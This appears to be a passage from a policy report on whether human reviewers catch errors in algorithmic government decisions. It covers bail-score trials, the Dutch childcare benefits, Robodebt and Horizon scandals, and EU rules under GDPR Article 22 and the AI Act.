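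Participants rated the biased model as just as fair as the other one, and those who said they had relied on the advice were no more likely to have followed it than the other participants. An agency therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they depend on the software.

### Why people improve on some machines and not others

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

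The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 on average. If the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Two tasks from a single set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

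For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 errors and people using the AI made 31, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected. For every 100 birds, they corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

If that is right, human review works worst where the machine is much better than the reviewer, which is also where an agency has the most reason to use the machine. AI has become much more capable since the experiments, which date from before mid-2023, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews. However, many of the participants were students or online workers rather than experienced officials.

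More than 95% of the systems had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to the AI and others to people in advance. On average, these combinations did better than the AI or people alone, but there were too few results to be confident that the gain was real.

### Judges who override a risk score

Courts provide some of the best evidence from real decisions. At a bail hearing, an American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often using a score that predicts whether the person will miss court or be arrested again. The selective labels problem arises here too, because nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released.

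*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge chose between simple release and cash bail, which requires the defendant to deposit money. The judge saw the algorithm's score and recommendation in 948 randomly chosen cases, but not in another 943.

Randomisation helps because the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well if released. Suppose each group has 1,000 people. In the group without scores, the judge releases 690 people who go on to behave well, and in the group with scores, 700. Then the group with scores should have about ten fewer people who faced cash bail but would have behaved well if released, even though nobody knows the exact number in either group.

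Showing the judge the recommendation did not change the judge's error rate in the trial. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and 75% when shown it, but the use of cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge alone, mainly because more people would have faced cash bail unnecessarily. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, but the model dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

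*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about judges in another court. The study examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

In some of those overrides, the judge may simply have been more lenient than the system's designers. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, they estimated the outcomes if the court had instead released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

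The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides no better than random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Both groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked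 in law enforcement.

The studies may conflict partly because they compared different things. The Dane County system recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, far more often than the judge imposed it, and the researchers counted the resulting unnecessary bail as errors. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness before making their comparisons. A score can rank defendants well and still lead to bad recommendations if its designers set the threshold too low. The remedy then is to raise the threshold for everyone rather than rely on a judge to correct cases one at a time. The two places also used different scoring systems, which may explain some of the conflict.

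In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. She suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the software's advice has an excuse if that person commits another crime. However, *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

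### Green's case against required oversight

Green read 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that they all assume people can reliably catch the machine's errors, and that nearly all the evidence is against this.

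His larger complaint is that even when that assumption is wrong, a promise of human oversight reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt a system they might otherwise have rejected. When the system fails, the blame falls on the official who accepted its output, not on the leaders who bought it or the company that sold it. HMRC's temporary workers, for example, processed the Child Benefit cases but had not designed the travel-data match or decided to stop payments before checking payroll records.

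Green's main example is a Wisconsin court case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending. The state's Supreme Court let judges consider the score in sentencing if they also used their own discretion, and required a written warning about its possible flaws. Green argues that these instructions are contradictory. Judges have no reason to look at the score unless it is allowed to affect the sentence, in which case they need some way of knowing when it is wrong.

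Green is equally sceptical of guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of real oversight. If a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer accepts 98% of its results, and pressure to disagree more often would only lead the reviewer to reject some correct ones. If officials often need to override a system, he thinks the agency should fix it or stop using it.

The evidence that people can't oversee algorithms is strong but has exceptions. Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their system's errors, and the best tenth of the bail judges also improved on their system. Green's claim that human oversight gives false reassurance is harder to test. Courts and agencies cite oversight as a safeguard, but they might have accepted the same systems without it.

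Green would keep human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to obtain public approval. The IRS would struggle to meet these requirements because it can't yet show that its models work better than the methods they replaced.

### Designing review that might work

One answer to Green is that agencies could design review much better. The bail judges saw the recommendation before they decided, usually made up their minds from a written report, and held hearings that generally lasted less than five minutes. An agency could change all of that. The evidence supports some of the measures proposed below better than others.

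Reviewers can decide each case before seeing the machine's output. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, a reviewer is wrong in 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 260 cases, and the machine is wrong in 80 of those. If the reviewer's decision always stands, 200 errors remain, twice as many as the machine made. If a second person instead examines the disagreements and gets 90% right, 46 errors remain, 26 among the disagreements and 20 in cases where the machine and the reviewer made the same mistake. This procedure takes a lot of staff time because someone has to work through every case without help. It also helps less if the machine and the reviewer rely on the same faulty record, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

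*Evidence the machine didn't have can help the reviewer.* In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff checked payroll records, which the matching rule had not used. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' decisions on average unless the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. But more human input isn't always better. In Dakar, officials' descriptions of properties made the valuation formula less accurate.

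Showing the reasons for a machine's decision helps a person challenge it, but may not help a reviewer catch errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference to performance. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Reasons are probably most useful when the reviewer can check them, as with a mismatch between a shipment's declared weight and its weight on the scale.

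Agencies should limit each officer's caseload to what the officer has time to review. An officer who needs ten minutes per case can review about 40 in a seven-hour day. If the software produces 400 flags a day, the agency needs ten officers or fewer flags. Otherwise, officers will end up approving flags without reviewing them. The limit should also allow for the time it takes to write up an override, because an officer who has to justify every override but can accept a result with one click will tend to accept.

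Reviewers should be able to override the machine in both directions. Ghana's customs officers can only raise the value the software assigns, so they can't correct an overvaluation. A reviewer who may only drop cases can't add one that the machine missed. Allowing changes in both directions gives dishonest or unskilled officials more room to make wrong ones, so their overrides need checking afterwards.

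*Published figures on overrides should include their results, not just how often they happen.* Override rates would not have distinguished the good bail judges from the bad ones. Publicity can also push reviewers in one direction. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain, then went back to normal. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests hardly changed.

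Angelova and colleagues suggest that the best reviewers should perhaps keep their discretion while the others follow the algorithm more strictly. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, their estimates were generally too imprecise to identify which judges were good.

*Seeded test cases* could solve that problem. The agency takes cases it has already settled, such as completed audits, attaches a right or wrong output to each, and mixes them into the reviewer's normal work. It can then measure how many wrong outputs the reviewer corrects and how many right ones the reviewer changes to wrong. If a reviewer corrects 50 out of 100 wrong outputs, their true correction rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

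The agency needs many more right outputs than wrong ones in the test to measure how often a reviewer spoils a right result by changing it to a wrong one. If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, the review helps only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 5.6% of the right results. If they spoil two out of 100 in the test, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. If they spoil ten out of 500, it is probably between 1% and 4%, which is low enough to show that their review helps. The settled cases used in the test must also have been decided correctly. If earlier auditors missed a fraud, a reviewer who finds it will be marked wrong.

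An agency can also test how well the reviewer and the machine work together by giving reviewers the machine's output in a random half of cases and withholding it in the rest, as in Dane County. Researchers have since run another such trial in Utah, and *Triage Score* (2026) uses it to compare judges alone, judges with a score, and the score alone. A tax agency could do the same with audits, as long as someone other than the reviewer checks the results.

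## Wrongful debts and convictions that rested on computer output

An agency that tests its reviewers can find out how many wrong results they accept. In the Netherlands, Australia and Britain, officials and courts accepted wrong computer output for years, and innocent people ended up with large debts or criminal records.

Only the Dutch system used machine learning. The Australian one divided annual income by 26 and the British one kept accounts, so neither was AI. They matter here because most of the harm happened after the computer produced its answer, when people in authority treated it as proof. More advanced software doesn't remove this danger, and it can make errors harder to contest. A parent can't recalculate a risk score built from dozens of indicators the way a worker with old payslips can redo a division.

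### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some parents have to pay money back. From 2013, the tax administration used a risk model to choose which applications its staff should check.

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) explains the model in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* ("The processing of the nationality of childcare benefit applicants"). The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery, to give each application a score between 0 and 1. Every month, staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

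One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationality raised the risk score, although the head of the benefits office said it could not produce a high score by itself. Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreigners qualify only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it raised the score of all foreigners, including those who clearly qualified. The office dropped the indicator in October 2018 after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications.

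Staff could not see why an application had a high score. They could hold back the payment and ask for documents, but they had no specific doubt for the documents to resolve. The government now counts an overly broad demand for documents as one sign that the tax administration treated a parent unfairly.

The rules that applied after a check did the most harm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the administration could reclaim the whole benefit over one missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Without looking at the case, the administration also labelled anyone who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them pay in instalments. A mother who had received €12,000 and was €200 behind with the nursery could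 therefore owe all €12,000, be given this label because of the size of the debt, and have to repay it all at once.

Several people and institutions could have stopped this. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The same year, the tax administration told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks, and it did not correct that statement until April 2019. DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the Raad van State, the top administrative court, upheld decisions against parents who went to court and later had to review its own conduct.

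A Dutch parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million over its use of nationality. It also fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a wider blacklist of suspected fraudsters, according to DutchNews (2022). Both fines only moved public money from one part of the state to another. Amnesty International cites a newspaper report that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax administration.

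### Compensation that is also slow and disputed

Almost 70,000 parents have applied for compensation. By the end of 2025, the redress agency had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house of parliament. A quick first check had missed 14,805 of these victims, about a third. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), a progress report, explains that the second assessment allowed more time, used more information and let parents tell their own story.

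Courts have ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a deadline, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines, or 79%. In June 2026 the Raad van State concluded that financial penalties for delay no longer worked as an incentive.

The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and expects to need up to €11.6 billion. The amount spent is about €158,000 per recognised parent, although the average award from the main assessment is only €40,400. The rest covers expenses such as private debts, payments to children and former partners, and the cost of running the scheme. The tax administration had been under pressure to recover enough money from suspected fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection.

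In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being entitled to it. The state secretary responsible, Sandra Palmen, rejected the claim in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the dispute is whether officials wrote to parents before stopping their benefits. Palmen says the mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied. She won't reassess the cases, partly because of the distress it would cause. So the state still can't say exactly whom it wronged. Better records of the original decisions would have made both the debts and the compensation easier to check.

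The Dutch data protection authority warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that agencies still widely used discriminatory algorithms, according to DutchNews' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Australian benefits for people with little or no work depend on their income each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the fortnightly incomes people had reported with the annual incomes in tax records. It relied heavily on *income averaging*, dividing a year's income by 26 and assuming the person earned that amount every fortnight. If the result suggested an overpayment, the person got a debt notice that no official had checked, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

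In an invented example with a simplified benefit, a woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other 13, so her annual income is $26,000. The benefit is $550 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $150.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $550 | $125 |
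| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,150 | $1,625 |
| Benefit she received | $7,150 | $7,150 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

The claimant reported her income truthfully, and the tax office has the right total for the year. The whole debt comes from averaging that total across fortnights. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people who claim benefits for part of a year usually don't.

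To disprove the debt, she would need payslips showing when she earned the money. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry, notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a former waiter might have to find five-year-old payslips from a café that had closed. The department didn't have to prove anything about any particular fortnight.

The scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 of them. The average of about $2,000 per person is a lot for someone on benefits, but hardly enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

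Some people appealed, and the tribunal that heard their cases repeatedly rejected income averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued anyway. A tribunal victory cancelled one person's debt but left the department free to use the same calculation for everyone else. Critics had publicly attacked the scheme since 2016, and officials had ignored advice that it might be unlawful. The government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019, the year a case reached the Federal Court. In 2020 it settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

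Officials could have found the problem before sending the first notice by comparing 100 averaged debts with payslips. Even if only one debt in ten was wrong, the chance of finding no errors would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

The Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It found that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports that the commission put its recommendations for legal action against individuals in a sealed chapter, so the published report did not identify them.

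### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters run local Post Office branches in Britain. Their branches used Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold £30,000 but the till contained £20,000, either £10,000 was missing or the records were wrong. The sub-postmaster could recount the cash, but only the Post Office and Fujitsu could investigate the software.

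The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, so it also controlled the evidence that could clear the defendants. Faults in its Horizon accounting system led to more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, according to Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight*, and many sub-postmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting.

A change in English law made these cases harder to defend. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise, as New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) explains.

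A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly. But a sub-postmaster challenging Horizon needs evidence of a fault, and that evidence is in technical records the prosecution holds. If she can't say what fault she is looking for, her request for those records is easy to dismiss as a fishing expedition.

The presumption was still in force in February 2026, when the House of Lords debated bringing section 69 back. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the change, withdrew it but urged the government to offer its own version at the next stage. The Ministry of Justice had asked for evidence on the question in January 2025. Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said work is under way to bring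 the issue to a "logical conclusion".

The ministry has reason to be cautious about changing the presumption, because text messages and social media posts are computer evidence too, and requiring proof that every phone worked properly would slow down ordinary trials. According to BCS, the professional body for computing, the ministry also blames the Post Office cases on deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says no change to the presumption could prevent such failures.

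That second argument is only partly convincing. A dishonest prosecutor could also have lied under section 69, but they would have needed a witness to state that Horizon was working properly, and the defence could have questioned that witness. Under the presumption, the prosecutor did not have to say anything about whether Horizon was working. Parliament could also limit any new rule to records that software generates itself, such as an account balance, and exclude text messages.

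Parliament eventually quashed many of the convictions through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 instead of waiting for individual appeals. Officials then had to work out whose convictions the Act covered. By October 2025 they had assessed 1,002 cases, identified 611 people with quashed convictions and written to 574 of them, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Victims* (2026).

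### A tax order that cited invented rulings

Generative AI can produce false reasons as well as false results. In March 2025 an officer at India's National Faceless Assessment Centre, where taxpayers and officials don't meet, issued a tax assessment against the company KMG Wires. The officer cited three court rulings to justify adding to the company's income, but the Bombay High Court said the rulings "do not exist at all", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*.

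The officer had also rejected some of the company's purchases, saying that a supplier had not answered an official notice. The supplier had in fact sent a detailed reply with documents, according to a summary of the ruling, *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bombay High Court)*. This mistake was unrelated to the invented rulings, and anyone who opened the file could have caught it.

In *KMG Wires (P.) Ltd. v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, the Bombay High Court cancelled the company's tax assessment in October 2025 and sent the case back for a new hearing, so the company may still owe some tax. The court held that officials who decide people's rights must verify AI results independently rather than rely on them blindly. It also required tax officers to give the taxpayer the basis and detailed workings of any proposed addition to their income, and to raise each issue in a formal notice first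 so that the taxpayer can answer it.

KMG Wires got its assessment cancelled in about seven months, much faster than most Dutch parents or British sub-postmasters got justice. It could afford to go to the High Court, which surely helped. But it also had written reasons it could check, since anyone can look up a court ruling and find that it doesn't exist. Dutch parents had no way to check a document that officials refused to name.

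### How responsibility gets lost

In each of the three scandals, many people could have questioned a wrong result. In the Dutch case, the model's designers could say that staff checked every flagged application, and staff could say that the model must have flagged an application for a reason. Managers could point to a strict law, and judges could assume that the tax administration had established the facts. Each explanation sounds reasonable, but together they left nobody responsible for finding out whether a parent had done anything wrong.

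Adding more checks can therefore do less good than it appears to. Suppose four people review each wrongful debt and each has a 50% chance of stopping it. If they judge independently, only about 6% of wrongful debts get through (0.5⁴). If each relies on the others and has only a 5% chance of stopping it, 81% get through (0.95⁴), though the agency can still truthfully say that four people reviewed each debt.

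Putting the burden of proof on the individual makes this worse, because officials no longer need to prove anything. Someone who can't find an old payslip looks the same in the records as someone who was overpaid. Failing to reply then counts against the person, as it does in the IRS's audits by mail.

When appeals are slow, an agency can also collect money for years before enough people win to show that its method is wrong, and it may treat each loss as an exception, as Australia's did. An agency could instead suspend collection on all similar debts once a tribunal rejects the method behind one of them. That would cost money if the tribunal was wrong, but the government could appeal quickly to a higher court for a ruling that covers everyone.

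Automation bias probably explains some of the failure to question results, but staff also had reasons not to check them closely. A Dutch official who cleared a suspected family reduced the savings that were supposed to pay for the fraud programme. Amnesty International lists whistle-blowers among the people whose warnings the authorities failed to act on.

### Were people to blame rather than machines?

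Defenders of automation can argue that these failures count against officials at least as much as against machines, because people designed all of the policies. Much of the evidence supports this argument. Officials chose to average incomes, ignored legal warnings and withheld evidence about Horizon. Dutch staff also searched for suspects by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert involving 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants.

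The Dutch model also seems to have played a limited part. If it sent staff 100 applications a month from 2013 to 2018, it sent 7,200 in total, while the government has recognised 43,753 parents as victims. Even if every flagged application came from a different innocent family, most victims must have got into trouble some other way, such as through investigations of whole childcare providers. Amnesty International, which strongly criticises the model, calls it a small but important part of the scandal.

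Automation still made a difference, because it let the department make false accusations without spending staff time on each one and removed most of the opportunities to notice them. Without software, Australian officials would have needed about 220 working years to spend an hour on each of 400,000 debts. That would have forced the department to be more selective, and staff who looked at payslips would soon have noticed that many of the debts weren't real.

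Courts also trusted computer output more than they would have trusted a person. If a clerk had kept a branch's accounts by hand, the defence could have questioned the clerk about mistakes in front of the jury, but the law presumed that Horizon's accounts were free of errors.

These cases also suggest that putting people back in charge is not enough. Staff checked the applications that the Dutch model flagged, and every sub-postmaster's conviction went through a court. More careful officials would not have saved a Dutch family from ruin if the rules still required them to reclaim a year's benefit over a missing signature.

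## Which decisions the law reserves for a person

Australia's income-averaging system sent out debt notices that no official had checked. An agency in the European Union would need specific legal permission to do this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts *solely automated decisions*, those with legal or similarly serious effects in which no person plays a meaningful part.

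Few countries require a person to make tax or customs decisions. Most let a machine decide as long as a person is available to reconsider the result, but they differ on what that person must do.

### What Article 22 forbids

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (SCHUFA, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. The ban has three exceptions: the person consents, a contract requires the automated decision, or a national or EU law authorises it and protects the person's rights. Companies usually rely on one of the first two, while a tax agency will normally need the third.

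A law that allows automated decisions is easy to justify, because Recital 71, part of the explanatory text at the front of the GDPR, lists preventing fraud and tax evasion as an example of its purpose. A parliament can therefore let a computer issue tax assessments.

Read literally, Article 22 guarantees the right to human intervention only for decisions based on consent or a contract. But the Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must also include this right, along with the rights to state one's case and to challenge the result. So even an agency with full permission to automate must assign a person to the case if the taxpayer asks.

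The EU may change these rules through a proposed amendment to the GDPR. In July 2026, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that governments had delayed a vote on the proposal because they disagreed about its content.

### When a score is the decision

A lender turned down a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the details secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

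The Court held that producing the score was itself a solely automated decision, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, the woman could not have found out how the score worked, because the lender didn't know and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. A tax agency could try to show that its own staff behave differently.

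That would be hard to show from the rate of agreement alone, since even a perfect reviewer rarely overrides an accurate model. A court would have to ask what evidence the reviewers had, how long they spent on each case, and what they did with cases the model had wrongly flagged. Most agencies probably couldn't answer the last question, though an agency that mixes test cases into its reviewers' work could.

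Whether Article 22 applies also depends on what the flag does. If it only adds a return to a list from which an auditor chooses, the article probably doesn't apply, because the taxpayer has lost nothing yet. If every flagged return gets an audit, the answer depends on whether a court considers months of producing records a serious enough effect. If the flag freezes a refund or stops a benefit, the article very likely applies unless a person first examines the case properly.

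The Dutch childcare benefits office would have struggled to pass this test, because its staff could hold back a payment without knowing why the model had flagged the application. But the GDPR took effect in May 2018, after most of the harm was done.

### A machine-set customs value

Suppose an EU country copied Ghana's rule that port officers may raise the value the software assigns to goods but not lower it. An officer would handle every shipment but could not help an importer whose goods the software had overvalued. For that importer, the decision would in practice be automated, even if it carried an officer's name.

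Article 22 of the GDPR would protect only some importers, because the regulation covers people and not companies. A sole trader could demand human intervention in an automated decision about their imports, but a limited company couldn't, even if the same software had made the same mistake about both.

Other laws partly fill this gap. EU customs law generally requires officials to explain their grounds to a trader, whether a person or a company, and hear its response before deciding against it. The WTO valuation rule also protects both people and companies, because it governs which price customs must use rather than who chooses it. That rule helps an importer with a genuine invoice more than a right to have an officer review the file would, because an officer who must follow the wrong method will reach the wrong value.

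### The right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked for an explanation, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to a woman whose credit it had assessed which of her personal data it had used and how, in terms she could understand. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, according to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). One good way to explain a result is to tell the person how different data would have changed it.

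An audit letter written this way might read: "We selected your return because you claimed €9,000 of travel on sales of €30,000. We would not have selected it if you had claimed less than €5,000." An honest taxpayer who had typed an extra zero could correct the mistake at once, but a dishonest one would claim €4,900 next year to avoid being selected.

The GDPR lets countries restrict access to information for the sake of tax collection, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Under the Court's approach to trade secrets, a company that wants to keep part of an explanation secret must show that part to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude everything a company calls a trade secret. The same approach might work for audit criteria. A tax agency could tell the taxpayer which figures looked wrong and show the exact thresholds only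 to a judge.

A customs value is easier to explain. If the software based the value on three other shipments of phones, customs can describe those shipments without naming the traders, and the importer can reply that the phones in them were a newer model.

The GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for solely automated decisions. If an agency persuades a court that its reviewers played a meaningful part, it may therefore owe the person less information about the score. Reviewers who examined the case can give their own reasons, but if they didn't examine it, the person gets neither a proper review nor an explanation of how the software worked.

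### A machine-proposed charge

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive governs personal data in criminal investigations and prosecutions. Its Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The article makes no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect under arrest can't easily refuse.

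The directive doesn't always require a person to decide whether to charge someone. For example, a country could pass a law that let software charge drivers with speeding, as long as the drivers could have a person review their case. But the directive forbids profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, religion or health, and a national law can't authorise it.

The SCHUFA ruling is relevant when a prosecutor signs a charge that software proposed. It concerned the GDPR, but Article 11 is worded similarly enough that a court would probably reason the same way. A prosecutor who reads the file and rejects weak cases is making the decision, but one who signs every proposal probably isn't, regardless of the indictment's form.

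The EU's AI Act also limits how prosecutors find suspects. It bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*. Software may still support a person's assessment of a suspect if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. A program that picked out an official as a likely bribe-taker because of his age, divorce and home town would be illegal. Comparing his salary with the price of his new flat is much safer legally, because someone can check both facts.

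### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

Under the GDPR, a decision falls outside Article 22 if a person meaningfully reviews it. The AI Act lists uses that count as high-risk, and a company can't avoid that classification merely by adding a reviewer, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Human review is instead one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems.

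Article 14 of the Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it is going wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article mentions automation bias by name, which is unusual for a statute. Another article requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. An agency could probably satisfy much of Article 14 with a well-designed interface and a training course, even if its reviewers make the results worse.

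These duties don't apply to most tax and customs software. Recital 59 excludes administrative work by tax and customs authorities from the high-risk category for law enforcement. The European Commission gives an example of a system that is not high-risk: one that estimates whether goods crossing a border break the rules. Software that picks tax returns for audit or estimates a customs value would normally not be high-risk either.

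The exemption depends on the task, not the agency. If customs officers use a system to profile suspected smugglers in a criminal investigation, the system is high-risk. A separate high-risk category covers systems used to assess whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. A model like the Dutch one would therefore probably be high-risk if a tax agency used it for childcare benefit. It probably would not be if the same agency used it for income tax, although the effect on a family that depends on a tax refund may be similar.

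Prosecutors' tools produce stranger results:

- *Checking evidence.* Software that judges whether a video is a deepfake is high-risk, because it evaluates how reliable the evidence is. Software that searches, sorts and translates millions of documents isn't, even though a missed email could send an innocent person to prison.
- *Proposing charges.* The list of high-risk uses for law enforcement doesn't mention choosing a charge. It does include profiling suspects, which would cover some charging software. Another entry covers software that helps a "judicial authority" apply the law to facts, but whether this includes prosecutors depends partly on how independent they are.

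For guidance on independence, the Commission points to cases about European arrest warrants. In 2019 the Court ruled that German prosecutors were too exposed to influence from ministers to issue these warrants, but it accepted Lithuania's prosecutor general. By that reasoning, a program that matched facts to offences without profiling anyone might be high-risk in Lithuania but not in Germany. This seems backwards, because a suspect needs more protection where a minister can pressure the prosecutor. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Court could read the Act differently.

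None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and they now start on December 2, 2027 for law enforcement and the justice system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems in use by then generally fall under the Act only if someone later changes their design significantly. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

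### Germany lets the computer assess

Since 2017, Germany's tax code has allowed tax offices to issue, correct and cancel assessments entirely by computer, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can provide such a reason by writing in the tax return's box for anything the standard fields don't cover, which takes the return out of fully automatic processing.

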